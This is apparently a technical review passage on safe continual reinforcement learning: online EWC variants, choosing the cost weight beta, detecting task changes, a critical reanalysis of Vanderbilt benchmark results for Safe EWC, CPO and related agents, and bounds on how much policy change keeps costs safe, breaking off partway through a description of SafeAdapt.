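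$$\bar F_i^{(k)} = \gamma\,\bar F_i^{(k-1)} + F_i^{(k)}$$

During the next task, the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i^{(k)}\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{(k)}\big)^2$. Here $\gamma$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor for rewards. As *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains, $\gamma=1$ counts every earlier task equally and $\gamma=0$ keeps only the last one. If each task adds an importance of 1 to some weight, the running total is:

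| Earlier tasks | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.44 | 1.88 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.22 | 1.98 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2 |

Online EWC therefore saves storage and avoids double-counting at any $\gamma$, but the penalty stays bounded only if $\gamma$ is below 1. A $\gamma$ below 1 also weakens the protection of old tasks. After six further tasks, the oldest task's importance keeps 53% of its weight at $\gamma=0.9$ and under 2% at $\gamma=0.5$. Schwarz and colleagues regard this as graceful forgetting, which frees capacity for new tasks. It can be unsafe, however, because a rare condition may also be the most dangerous one. A vehicle that drives on ice once a year could lose most of the penalty protecting that skill before the next winter.

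Moving the anchor to the latest weights also causes some forgetting, because nothing then pulls the network back towards the weights it had after the older tasks. Schwarz and colleagues report that the network retains older tasks less well as a result.

They also rescale each task's importances before adding them. Otherwise, less random policies would tend to get more protection, regardless of how much their tasks matter. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) rescales every later task's importances to match the first task's mean, because scaling each task to a mean of 1 would have changed the effective λ by several orders of magnitude. For example, if the first task's mean importance is 0.001, scaling it to 1 makes a λ of 10 act like 10,000.

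Implementations also differ in where they apply $\gamma$. Schwarz and colleagues use it in the update and multiply the whole penalty by it, while the memorisation paper uses it only in the update. The extra factor is constant, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it halves the penalty for the same λ.

A third variant replaces the running total with a moving average, so the penalty's overall strength stays about the same from task to task. According to *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), this makes the method a little less sensitive to its settings.

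The name "online EWC" does not always match the method used. The 2025 Vanderbilt paper reports testing online EWC in its abstract, but its method section describes a separate Fisher estimate and penalty for each task. The 2026 paper mentions online EWC as an alternative but says its sequences were too short to need it.

### When the agent stops learning

Too strong a penalty reduces plasticity. In a safe agent, this can cause safety violations as well as lower the reward, as with the car that brakes on ice as if the road were dry.

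But networks can also lose plasticity through long training, even without a penalty on change. Training a copy of the network with λ at 0 from the start of a new task can tell the two causes apart. If the copy learns much faster than the original, the penalty is too strong. If the copy learns slowly and a freshly initialised network does not, the original has lost plasticity, and lowering λ will not help.

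Schwarz and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by using two networks. The first learns the new task with no penalty. The second then learns to imitate the first, while an online EWC penalty protects the skills the second network has stored from earlier tasks. The imitation loss compares action probabilities, so its size does not depend on the reward scale. That makes one λ more likely to suit tasks with very different rewards. The drawback for safety is that the first network acts during training on a new task, and no penalty preserves the cautious behaviour it learned earlier.

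Some evidence suggests that loss of plasticity is not always the main problem. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated robots whose mass drifted over time. Methods that preserve old weights, including online EWC, outperformed methods that reset parts of the network to restore plasticity. These changes in mass were gradual, though, and the tasks had no safety cost. A robot that suddenly loses a leg probably needs more plasticity than one that slowly gets heavier.

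### Choosing beta

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues set β to 5 by dividing the largest reward that PPO with EWC achieved by the largest cost, to make the two equally important. This value makes sense for HalfCheetah because the fastest agents earned almost 5 per step and a step over the speed limit has a cost of 1, so one violation cancels the reward of a very good step.

This is more than is needed to deter the robot. Running at 5 m/s instead of 3.2 m/s gains it only about 1.8 in reward per step, so any β above 1.8 makes obeying the limit more rewarding in the long run. A better starting point for β is the largest reward gain from a violation divided by the cost of that violation, plus a margin for error.

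The 2026 study kept β at 5 on all three benchmarks, although the arm's cost is measured in degrees. A mug lying flat therefore reduces the agent's reward by 450 per step, and even the 25-degree tilt that Coursey and colleagues consider acceptable reduces it by 125.

The original rule would give 5 here only if the arm could earn 450 per step. The reward comes from Meta-World, the set of robotic arm tasks the benchmark builds on, and the study does not report how large it is per step. Anyone repeating the experiment should log the reward per step first. If the best step earned 10, the rule would give a β of 10/90, or about 0.11, and 5 would be 45 times too large. With a penalty that large, the arm's safest policy might be to stay away from the mug and never attempt the task.

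An oversized β may partly explain why Safe EWC rarely completed the arm tasks, but it is unlikely to be the only reason. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which have no fixed β, also failed on these tasks, though their very strict cost limit may have had a similar effect. The task may also be hard for these algorithms with a mug in the way.

A short experiment could separate these explanations. It would train Safe EWC on the button task alone with β at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and PPO-Lag on the same task with its current limit and a much looser one. Forgetting cannot affect the result because there are no earlier tasks to remember. If success rises sharply at a lower β or a looser limit, the original settings caused the low success.

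The same kind of run is a sensible way to choose β in general. The value to use in the search for λ is the smallest one that keeps cost within the limit on every seed. β should be chosen before λ because it changes which policy the anchor preserves. A β that works on the first task may be wrong for a later one with different rewards, so it needs checking there too.

### When nobody announces the change

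Both Vanderbilt studies tell EWC when a task ends, but a deployed robot may have to work it out.

Fault detection, which Coursey and colleagues suggested in 2025, is the most direct option for machines. A monitor that compares a motor's current or a joint's position with the expected value can report a failure without waiting for the reward to fall. If it also identifies the faulty part, the agent can tell which task it is in and retrieve the right anchor.

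A more general option is to detect task changes from the statistics of the agent's experience. Schwarz and colleagues suggest using the reward, and note that detecting a change, which is all online EWC requires, is much easier than identifying the new task. However, reward alone is a weak signal for safety. A car may drive as fast on ice as on a dry road and earn the same reward until it has to brake. The detector should also monitor the cost signal and how well a model of the vehicle predicts its next state.

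The agent keeps training until a task change is detected. If a detector needs 20 HalfCheetah episodes to detect that the leg is missing, the network has by then trained on the damaged body for 20,000 steps, so its weights are no longer the ones to preserve. The old body is also unavailable for the rollout that estimates the importances. To solve both problems, the algorithm can save a copy of the network and a sample of recent states at regular intervals. After an alarm, it can go back to the last copy from before the change and compute the importances on the states saved with it. This does not require the old environment, because the saved policy can choose actions in stored states.

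Missing a task change is usually a more serious error than detecting one that did not happen. If the agent moves from task A to task B without detecting the change, it never saves an anchor for A. Training on B can then overwrite the skills and safe behaviour learned on A, because only anchors from earlier tasks constrain it. When the agent detects the next change, it saves the policy for B, which may no longer perform A well or safely.

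A false alarm adds an anchor in the middle of a task. With separate penalties, this needlessly restricts the network, and an early false alarm also preserves a half-trained and possibly unsafe policy. A detector that checks after every 1,000-step episode and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time will add about one false anchor per million steps, doubling the number of anchors on HalfCheetah. Before keeping a new anchor, the algorithm could compare its policy with the previous one on both sets of saved states. If the two barely differ, it could keep only the later and safer one.

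Chua and colleagues recompute the Fisher values every 10,000 steps, the length of one episode in their robot simulations, instead of detecting task changes. They tried λ at 12, 25, 75, 125 and 175, and 25 worked best. Their penalty applies to networks that estimate value, while the Vanderbilt studies apply theirs to the actor, so 25 should not be copied to Safe EWC.

Updating the anchor at fixed intervals suits slow drift better than a long absence from a task. If the anchor moves to the latest weights each time, the penalty slows forgetting but cannot stop it. For example, suppose the penalty pulls seven times as hard as the new task and the weight settles before each update. In each interval, the weight then moves an eighth of the remaining distance to the value that is best for the new task. After ten intervals, it has moved 74% of the original distance. With intervals of 10,000 steps,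 this takes only a tenth of one HalfCheetah stretch.

Decay has to be much slower as well. At $\gamma=0.9$ per interval, an importance loses half its weight in about 66,000 steps, but a damaged HalfCheetah body returns only after 2 million steps. Keeping half the weight for that long requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.9965. The running total can then grow to 289 times a single estimate, so λ would have to shrink to match.

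Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but also to need less adaptation. That is reasonable for reward, but whether it holds for safety depends on how close the agent is to its limit. A small loss of grip can cause a crash if the car was already braking late.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns the new task but loses the old one | λ too small, or a missed task change | Confirm that an anchor exists for the old task, then raise λ tenfold |
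| Each new task goes worse than the last | Penalties adding up | Train a copy with λ at 0 |
| The copy with λ at 0 also learns slowly | Loss of plasticity | Train a fresh network on the same task |
| Cost is low but the agent rarely completes the task | β too large | Compare β times the largest cost with the largest reward per step |
| Reward and cost are both high | β too small | Compare β times the cost of a violation with the reward it gains |
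| Old violations return late in the sequence | Anchors from early, unsafe policies | Test each saved policy's cost in simulation |
| More anchors than real task changes | False alarms | Compare the policies of consecutive anchors |

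## What the benchmark comparisons show

Only the two Vanderbilt studies have compared these algorithms on reward, forgetting and safety cost together. The 2025 study ran three algorithms on two robots. The 2026 study ran seven on three benchmarks and an eighth on one of them. Both used five random seeds. In both, Safe EWC broke the speed limit far less than PPO with EWC and forgot less than CPO, but it is much less clear that EWC is the reason.

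### The 2025 study

Coursey and colleagues trained CPO, PPO with EWC, and Safe EWC on HalfCheetah and Ant for eight stretches of a million steps each. Each cell below gives figures for the intact body, the body without its back leg or legs, and the body without its front leg or legs, in that order. Negative forgetting means that the agent did better when it returned to a body it had trained on before.

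| Robot and algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CPO | 2,034 / 1,612 / 1,123 | 47 / 68 / 108 | 787 / 386 / 630 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC | 4,690 / 1,707 / 1,386 | 26 / 72 / 31 | 25,044 / 1,074 / 707 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe EWC | 2,693 / 1,634 / 1,144 | 20 / 62 / 36 | 680 / 396 / 17 |
| Ant, CPO | 2,901 / 2,634 / 2,590 | 15 / 51 / 44 | 874 / 914 / 872 |
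| Ant, PPO with EWC | 3,973 / 2,407 / 3,103 | −402 / −7 / 21 | 11,543 / 2,551 / 6,847 |
| Ant, Safe EWC | 2,881 / 2,319 / 2,739 | −507 / −17 / 32 | 323 / 218 / 305 |

Safe EWC forgot less than CPO on all six bodies and had a lower cost on five of them. But on HalfCheetah without its back leg, all three agents lost 62% to 72% of their reward, so EWC gave little or no protection there.

The Ant's costs are low partly because both EWC agents learned slowly. For the first four to five million steps, neither moved fast enough to break the speed limit often, while CPO had already learned a reasonable gait.

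The main comparison does not include plain PPO, which makes the forgetting scores hard to interpret. CPO builds on TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm, while the other two agents use PPO. If PPO by itself forgets less than TRPO, PPO with EWC would have forgotten less than CPO even if EWC had no effect.

### The 2026 study

In 2026, Coursey and colleagues added plain PPO, PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, CF-EWC and an experience replay agent, as well as the robotic arm benchmark. The replay agent ran only on HalfCheetah, because its store of five million past steps needed too much memory on the other two. It drew half of each update from that store and learned very little, with an average final reward of 505. Nolle and colleagues explain that replay suits PPO badly because old policies produced the stored actions, so gradients computed from them may not improve the current policy.

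The table gives the main results for six of the algorithms. For the arm, the first column of scores is the success rate.

| Benchmark and algorithm | Final reward or success | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** | | | |
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
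| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| **Ant** | | | |
| PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 ± 93 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |
| **Robotic arm** | | | |
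| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe algorithms tend to forget and continual ones tend to break the safety limit. They consider Safe EWC the best compromise on all three benchmarks, but add that no existing method solves the problem.

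The spreads after the ± signs are calculated differently for the running robots and the arm. For the running robots, each is the average of three standard deviations, one per body. For example, PPO's costs on HalfCheetah had standard deviations of 7,115, 502 and 661, which average 2,759. For the arm, the spread covers all 15 combinations of seed and task, so it also includes the differences between tasks. This is one reason the arm's spreads are so large, though even within single tasks they are often larger than the means.

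The later paper almost certainly reused the earlier runs for CPO, so its CPO results on the Ant are not a new test. CPO's rewards and costs on all three bodies match the 2025 figures, including the standard deviations. The other algorithms have new figures.

### What EWC adds to PPO

The comparison with plain PPO shows the effect of EWC alone. On HalfCheetah, normalised forgetting was 0.242 both with and without EWC. The raw loss in reward was also nearly equal, at 649 with EWC and 660 without it.

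The next table breaks the loss down by body. For the Ant, it includes only the body without front legs, because the PPO-based agents improved on the other two bodies between visits.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, intact | HalfCheetah, no front leg | HalfCheetah, no back leg | Ant, no front legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 591 ± 275 | 266 ± 89 | 1,124 ± 745 | 602 ± 310 |
| PPO with EWC | 694 ± 397 | 350 ± 131 | 903 ± 475 | 677 ± 389 |
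| CF-EWC | 709 ± 293 | 191 ± 121 | 906 ± 392 | 595 ± 475 |
| Safe EWC | 363 ± 204 | 165 ± 186 | 703 ± 413 | 783 ± 438 |
| PPO-Lag | 284 ± 220 | 455 ± 283 | 1,139 ± 263 | 537 ± 380 |
| CPPO-PID | 273 ± 238 | 407 ± 186 | 871 ± 479 | 375 ± 302 |
| CPO | 813 ± 272 | 976 ± 163 | 2,078 ± 464 | 1,075 ± 428 |

With EWC, PPO lost more performance than without it on two of the HalfCheetah bodies and less on the third. It also lost slightly more on the Ant without front legs, the only Ant body with much forgetting to prevent. None of these differences is large compared with the variation between seeds. On the arm, EWC lowered normalised forgetting from 0.440 to 0.366. Most of the improvement came from the drawer task, where the success rate fell by 0.25 between visits instead of 0.40, but both drops have standard deviations above 0.3.

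Even in this comparison, the two methods differ by more than EWC, because Coursey and colleagues searched for settings separately for PPO and for PPO with EWC. The search gave PPO with EWC 64 neurons on the Ant and 128 on the arm, while PPO got 32 on both. The batch sizes also differed on all three benchmarks. The higher reward of PPO with EWC on the Ant could therefore come from the larger network as easily as from EWC.

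PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO in the 2025 study, but most of the gap between CPO and the EWC agents probably comes from the underlying algorithm and its settings. Plain PPO also forgot much less than CPO in the 2026 results (0.242 against 0.588 on HalfCheetah and 0.022 against 0.303 on the Ant). Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO's faster learning on the Ant may play a part, since an agent that is still far from its best has more room to improve between visits.

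However, in the two-task trial that Coursey and colleagues used to choose λ in 2025, every value they tried reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO. That study estimated the importances from the last 20 episodes of a task, while the 2026 study used only the last episode. The 2026 estimates were probably noisier, which may have made EWC less effective.

Safe algorithms do not generally forget more than unconstrained ones. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID enforce a cost limit, yet their normalised forgetting on HalfCheetah was 0.284 and 0.242, close to that of plain PPO, and both forgot less than PPO on the Ant. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that CPPO-PID retained its knowledge well on HalfCheetah and that the advantage of a safe continual method depends on the algorithm and the environment. Of the safe algorithms, only CPO forgot heavily on both running robots.

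### How much of Safe EWC's result comes from EWC

Safe EWC makes two changes to PPO: it subtracts the cost from the reward, and it adds the anchor. Measuring what each contributes takes four runs, and the studies report only three of them. These are the HalfCheetah results:

| | No anchor | EWC anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | PPO: forgetting 0.242, cost 7,368 | PPO with EWC: forgetting 0.242, cost 6,423 |
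| Reward minus 5 × cost | Not reported | Safe EWC: forgetting 0.180, cost 393 |

Safe EWC used the same settings as PPO with EWC, apart from the cost penalty. If the drop in forgetting from 0.242 to 0.180 is more than chance, it therefore comes from the shaped reward, either alone or combined with the anchor. The anchor by itself had no measurable effect.

A shaped reward could plausibly reduce forgetting without an anchor, because a robot that obeys the speed limit never learns the fastest gait and so has less reward to lose. When the agents returned to the intact HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had lost 363 in reward and PPO had lost 591, but each loss was about 15% of that agent's average final reward.

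CPPO-PID controls cost but has no forgetting penalty. On the intact HalfCheetah it lost 273, less than Safe EWC, and on the Ant its normalised forgetting was 0.013, compared with 0.051 for Safe EWC. These gaps are too small, given the spreads, to show that CPPO-PID forgets less, but they also provide no evidence that Safe EWC's anchor helped in either case.

Safe EWC scores better overall than CPPO-PID on HalfCheetah because of its results on the damaged bodies, but the averaging exaggerates its lead. Each body counts for a third of the score, although the intact body recurs three times per run and each damaged body only once. Averaged by body, Safe EWC lost 411 and CPPO-PID lost 517. If every recurrence counts equally, the losses are 392 and 420, and the gap shrinks from 106 to 28.

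It is unknown how much of Safe EWC's result comes from EWC, because no one has run the method with λ set to 0 and everything else unchanged. The test would take little compute, since a HalfCheetah seed took four to six hours on the group's workstation. If forgetting came out near 0.18, the EWC anchor would be adding nothing on this benchmark. A result nearer PPO-Lag's 0.284 would suggest that the anchor does help once the policy is worth preserving.

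### Why the costs are not like for like

CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID had a cost limit of 25, while Safe EWC lost 5 in reward for every step over the speed limit. An agent with 20 violations per episode is already within the cost limit, so it has no reason to slow down further. Under Safe EWC's penalty, the same agent could still gain up to 100 in reward by avoiding those violations. Safe EWC should therefore end up with a lower cost even if it is no better at controlling cost.

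How far the constrained agents were from their limit depends on how often the software logged the cost. If it logged one average per 20,000 steps, a visit would have 50 entries, and an agent exactly at the limit would have a total of 1,250. On the intact HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID's total of 1,075 would then be within the limit, and PPO-Lag's 1,611 would be over it. PPO's total of 20,007 would mean about 400 violations per episode, which is plausible for a robot with an average final reward of almost 3,900. Safe EWC's total of 433 would reflect a stricter requirement than the limit set for CPPO-PID.

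On the Ant, Safe EWC's advantage is at least consistent. Its total cost was 312, against 801 for CPPO-PID, and was lower on each body, with small spreads. The two agents had almost the same final reward (2,690 and 2,689), so the extra caution apparently did not make Safe EWC slower by the end of training. It may still have moved more slowly early in training, as in 2025. A fairer test would lower CPPO-PID's limit until its cost matched Safe EWC's, then compare their reward and forgetting.

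The HalfCheetah results are less clear. On the intact body, Safe EWC's cost was about half of CPO's (433 ± 138 against 832 ± 89). On the body without a front leg, the safer algorithm differed between the two studies. CPO's cost was 630 and Safe EWC's was 17 in the 2025 study, but CPO's was 39 and Safe EWC's was 359 in the 2026 study.

A single bad run may explain the second result. Safe EWC's cost without the front leg had a standard deviation of 613, far above its mean. Four seeds with a cost of about 50 and one with about 1,580 would produce those figures. The cost without the back leg, 387 ± 607, has the same pattern. Such a run is noise in a five-seed average, but somebody deploying one robot could face a one-in-five chance of getting an agent that breaks the limit thirty times as often as the others.

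### The jump in violations on the arm

The strongest evidence that an agent can forget a safety rule is that CPO's cost jumped each time the arm started the button task, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC showed no such jump, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that it retained the rule while CPO forgot it. They also note that Safe EWC's success rate was probably low because the agent prioritised safety over the task.

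The results for each task give a different picture of Safe EWC. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the total cost.

| Algorithm | Faucet | Button | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.90 / 289,831 | 1.00 / 4,296 | 0.77 / 42,504 |
| CPO | 0.65 / 106,108 | 1.00 / 8,388 | 0.90 / 91,957 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.04 / 30,671 | 0.28 / 121,709 | 0.04 / 14,895 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.00 / 23,787 | 0.03 / 4,843 | 0.00 / 25,539 |
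| PPO with EWC | 0.79 / 236,858 | 1.00 / 39,557 | 0.85 / 114,344 |
| Safe EWC | 0.03 / 16,750 | 0.39 / 42,172 | 0.00 / 16,121 |
| CF-EWC | 0.67 / 215,465 | 0.99 / 6,588 | 0.71 / 156,724 |

On the button task, Safe EWC's total cost was five times CPO's, even though CPO's cost jumped there. The jump must therefore have been brief, and Safe EWC must have incurred more cost during the rest of the visit. One unlucky seed cannot explain the gap. Safe EWC's total cost had a mean of 42,172 and a standard deviation of 30,739 across five seeds, so the four lowest-cost seeds must average at least 26,800.

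On this task, learning the task well seems to have protected the mug better than the safety penalty did. Plain PPO, which took no account of the mug, had the lowest cost and succeeded every time. The quickest route to the button may avoid the mug, so an arm that has learned that route well does little damage. Safe EWC's arm succeeded less than half the time and may have knocked the mug with clumsy movements.

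Safe EWC's low average cost on the robot arm comes from the faucet and drawer tasks, which it almost never completed. The plots support the claim that CPO became less safe when the task changed, but they are weak evidence that Safe EWC retained the safety rule.

CPO's advantage over PPO on the arm is also uncertain. CPO's cost was lower than PPO's only on the faucet task and about twice as high on the other two, although Coursey and colleagues write that CPO succeeded about as often as PPO at roughly half the cost. PPO's faucet cost was 289,831 ± 362,416, which could come from four seeds at about 109,000 and one at about a million. If so, PPO's faucet cost without that one seed would be almost the same as CPO's.

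PPO with EWC is the clearest case of one run dominating an average. Its button cost was 39,557 ± 77,616. Costs cannot be negative, so with five seeds, a spread that large is possible only if one seed produced nearly all of the cost. A median or the five separate results would be more informative than these means.

### What survives

The four algorithms that use cost in training greatly reduced it on the running robots. On the intact HalfCheetah, their total costs were between 433 and 1,611, compared with 20,007 for PPO and 17,594 for PPO with EWC. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, even with only five seeds. An agent needs some form of cost in its training to achieve these reductions, and EWC's forgetting penalty does not replace it.

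The results also support the finding that CPO forgets heavily on the running robots. It lost more reward than every PPO-based agent on every HalfCheetah body and on the Ant without front legs. A practitioner who needs a cost limit and expects old conditions to return has good reason to try CPPO-PID before CPO.

Safe EWC is a reasonable choice for tasks like the two running robots, where it earned at least as much reward as CPPO-PID and had a lower total cost. This holds even if EWC did not cause these results, though a simpler agent without the EWC penalty might do equally well.

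There is little reason to use CF-EWC. Its gains over PPO with EWC on the running robots were smaller than the variation between seeds, although Coursey and colleagues credit it with higher reward and less forgetting. On the arm it did worse on both success and forgetting, and it did not reliably reduce cost on any benchmark.

None of the seven algorithms tested on the arm combined high success, low forgetting and low cost. The agents that completed most tasks often tipped the mug and forgot a good deal, and the three with low forgetting scores had learned very little. The cost settings may partly explain this, since both the limit of 25 and a β of 5 were very strict for a cost measured in degrees. The arm results are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform with better settings.

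### Later and independent studies

No independent group appears to have rerun the Vanderbilt comparison. Tomashevskiy tested safe continual learning on simulated highway merging in 2026, but compared his method only with an unconstrained agent and one with fixed constraints. Over 30 runs from ten seeds, the unconstrained agent averaged 165 violations, the agent with fixed constraints 4.8 and the agent with his adaptive constraints 1.6. Their rewards were 178, 119 and 110 respectively. Most of the safety gain came from having constraints at all, as it did on the running robots. The experiment provides no evidence about EWC because it does not measure forgetting.

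The parking study by Nolle and colleagues comes closer to the missing Vanderbilt run. Their reward penalises collisions, much like Safe EWC's shaped reward, and they trained PPO on it with and without EWC. Even the best EWC setting reduced forgetting only modestly, which suggests that EWC adds a little to a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour. They counted successful parking but did not separate crashes from timeouts, so EWC's effect on safety is unknown.

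According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, many reports of successful protection against forgetting come from image classification, and studies that also test the same methods in reinforcement learning tend to find them less effective there.

Anisimov and colleagues report the clearest benefit of EWC for safety. In Frozen Lake, the trajectory safety rate on the original task was 0.60 after training on new holes with EWC, compared with 0.10 with ordinary PPO. In Poisoned Apple, EWC made no difference to either safety rate.

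The starting policy may explain why EWC did more for safety in Frozen Lake than on the running robots. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole ends the episode before the agent reaches its reward, so a policy that succeeds on the original task is also safe, and EWC has safe behaviour to preserve. On HalfCheetah, PPO learns to run faster than is safe, so EWC has no safe behaviour to preserve.

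## Guaranteeing safety on earlier tasks

In Frozen Lake, EWC started with a policy that was safe on the original task, but after training on new holes, only 60% of its episodes on the original task were safe. In a 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues, Safe EWC greatly reduced speeding, but some violations remained. Neither result is good enough for a machine that must never act unsafely. Before such a machine returns to an old task, someone has to show that retraining has not made it unsafe there.

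Forgetting penalties limit how far a policy changes. In principle, a small enough change guarantees safety on the old task, but the difficulty is how small it has to be.

### How little the policy may change

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the retrained one. In a given state, the total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. If one policy brakes with probability 0.90 and the other with 0.85, and both otherwise accelerate, the distance is 0.05. Suppose this distance is at most $\tau$ in every state, the old task returns with its dynamics unchanged, and the cost is 0 or 1 at each of $H$ steps.

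We can imagine running both policies side by side from the same starting state, with the same random numbers. In the braking example, both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1. The first brakes if the number is below 0.90 and the second if it is below 0.85, so they act differently 5% of the time. In general, the two policies can share their random draws so that they choose different actions with probability at most $\tau$ per step.

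Until the first difference, both agents are in the same state and have the same cost. By step $t$ there have been $t$ chances to differ, so the probability that they have done so is at most $t\tau$. After that, the new policy's cost can exceed the old one's by at most 1 per step. Adding up over the episode gives

$$\text{rise in expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\,\tau \;=\; \tau\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

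For an episode of 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is $500{,}500\,\tau$. If the expected cost may rise by at most 25, $\tau$ can be at most about 0.00005. By Pinsker's inequality, $\tau \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, keeping the KL divergence below $2\tau^2$, or about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, is enough to ensure this.

For a single Gaussian motor command, a KL divergence that small lets the mean move by only a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. The KL target for a single PPO update in the Vanderbilt experiments was 0.02, which is 4 million times larger. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a $\tau$ of 0.1, and the bound then permits cost to rise by 50,050 in an episode whose total cost cannot exceed 1,000.

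Longer episodes make this much worse. With ten times as many steps and the same permitted rise, the KL limit is 10,000 times smaller. The bound for CPO grows in a similar way, with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $H^2$.

The bound is loose for most robots because it assumes that, after the first different action, the new policy violates the limit on every remaining step and the old one on none. A HalfCheetah that pushes slightly too hard once will usually slow down again. If one different action, followed by a return to the old policy, can change the total cost by at most $k$, the rise is at most $\tau H k$. With $k = 10$, the permitted $\tau$ is 50 times larger, at 0.0025. The KL limit is then about 0.00001, still far below what PPO allows in one update.

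But nobody can improve much on the original bound without knowing something about the environment. Suppose one action, available at every step, would break the robot and incur a cost of 1 for each step from then on, and the old policy never takes it. A new policy that takes it with probability 0.00005 per step has an expected cost of 24.6, almost the full 25 that the original bound allows. To use the better bound, a designer has to show that the robot can recover from mistakes on this task.

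Limiting the ratio of action probabilities has the same weakness. Anisimov and colleagues describe SPoRt, a 2025 method that caps how much more likely a new policy can make any action, and note that its safety bound becomes useless for long episodes. Even if no action becomes more than 1% more likely, a particular 1,000-step episode can become about 21,000 times more likely ($1.01^{1000}$).

### Why a penalty does not enforce the bound

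EWC cannot guarantee that the policy stays within even a generous limit on KL divergence, because its penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, competes with the new task's loss. For example, if a weight is anchored at 1 with a Fisher value of 1, and the new task's loss is $(\theta-3)^2/2$, the weight settles $2/(1+\lambda)$ away from its anchor. With $\lambda = 10$, the distance is 0.18 and the estimated KL divergence is about 0.017. Reducing the divergence to 5 in a billion takes a $\lambda$ of about 20,000, at which the weight hardly moves. A later task with twice the gradient at the anchor would need about 40,000. The designer has to choose $\lambda$ before knowing the gradients of future tasks, so no fixed value can guarantee the limit.

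The penalty also controls an average over sampled states, whereas the bound requires a limit in every state. Suppose a policy is unchanged in 999 of 1,000 sampled states, but in the other its chance of braking falls from 99.9% to 25%. The KL divergence there is about 1.4, yet the average is only 0.0014. If that state comes just before a collision, the low average does not mean the policy is safe.

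The limit must also apply to the old task's states. For models that process images and text, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual KL penalty instead measures how much the policy changes on the current task.

A designer could replace the penalty with a hard limit on the same quantity. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) considers the loss of safe behaviour from adapting a large pretrained model. Under a second-order approximation, the loss from an update $\delta$ is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, so the updates within the limit form an ellipsoid around the old weights. How safe these updates are depends on how accurate the approximation is. In the braking example, the Fisher estimate was 43 times too small, so an update could lie well inside the ellipsoid and still make the policy unsafe.

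None of these limits covers new dynamics. The side-by-side argument assumes that the same action has the same effect before and after retraining. If the probabilities of the next state also change, by a total variation distance of up to $\eta$, the bound gains another term:

$$\text{rise in expected cost} \;\le\; \tau\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} + \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

In a deterministic simulator, $\eta$ is 1 as soon as an action leads to even a slightly different state. The extra term is then 499,500 for a 1,000-step episode, so the bound is useless even if the policy has not changed. This also matters when the agent goes back to an old task, because a repaired leg may not behave exactly like the original.

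### How SafeAdapt certifies a range of weights

SafeAdapt (Anisimov et al., 2026) avoids the build-up over time by checking individual decisions. A policy that chooses a safe action in every dangerous state has zero cost on the old task, however long the episode is. The method therefore looks for a range of weights in which every policy chooses only safe actions, and keeps later training inside that range.

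1. Label the unsafe actions. A function marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to harm on the next step. In Frozen Lake, the rule is that an agent next to a hole must not move towards it.
2. List the dangerous states, which are those with at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions in each.
3. Train a policy on the old task until it chooses a safe action in every state on the list.
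4. Find a box around this policy's weights in which every possible policy passes the same test. The box gives each weight $i$ a half-width $\alpha_i$, so the weight may lie anywhere between $\theta^*_i - \alpha_i$ and $\theta^*_i + \alpha_i$.
5. Train on the new task with PPO. After each gradient step, move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

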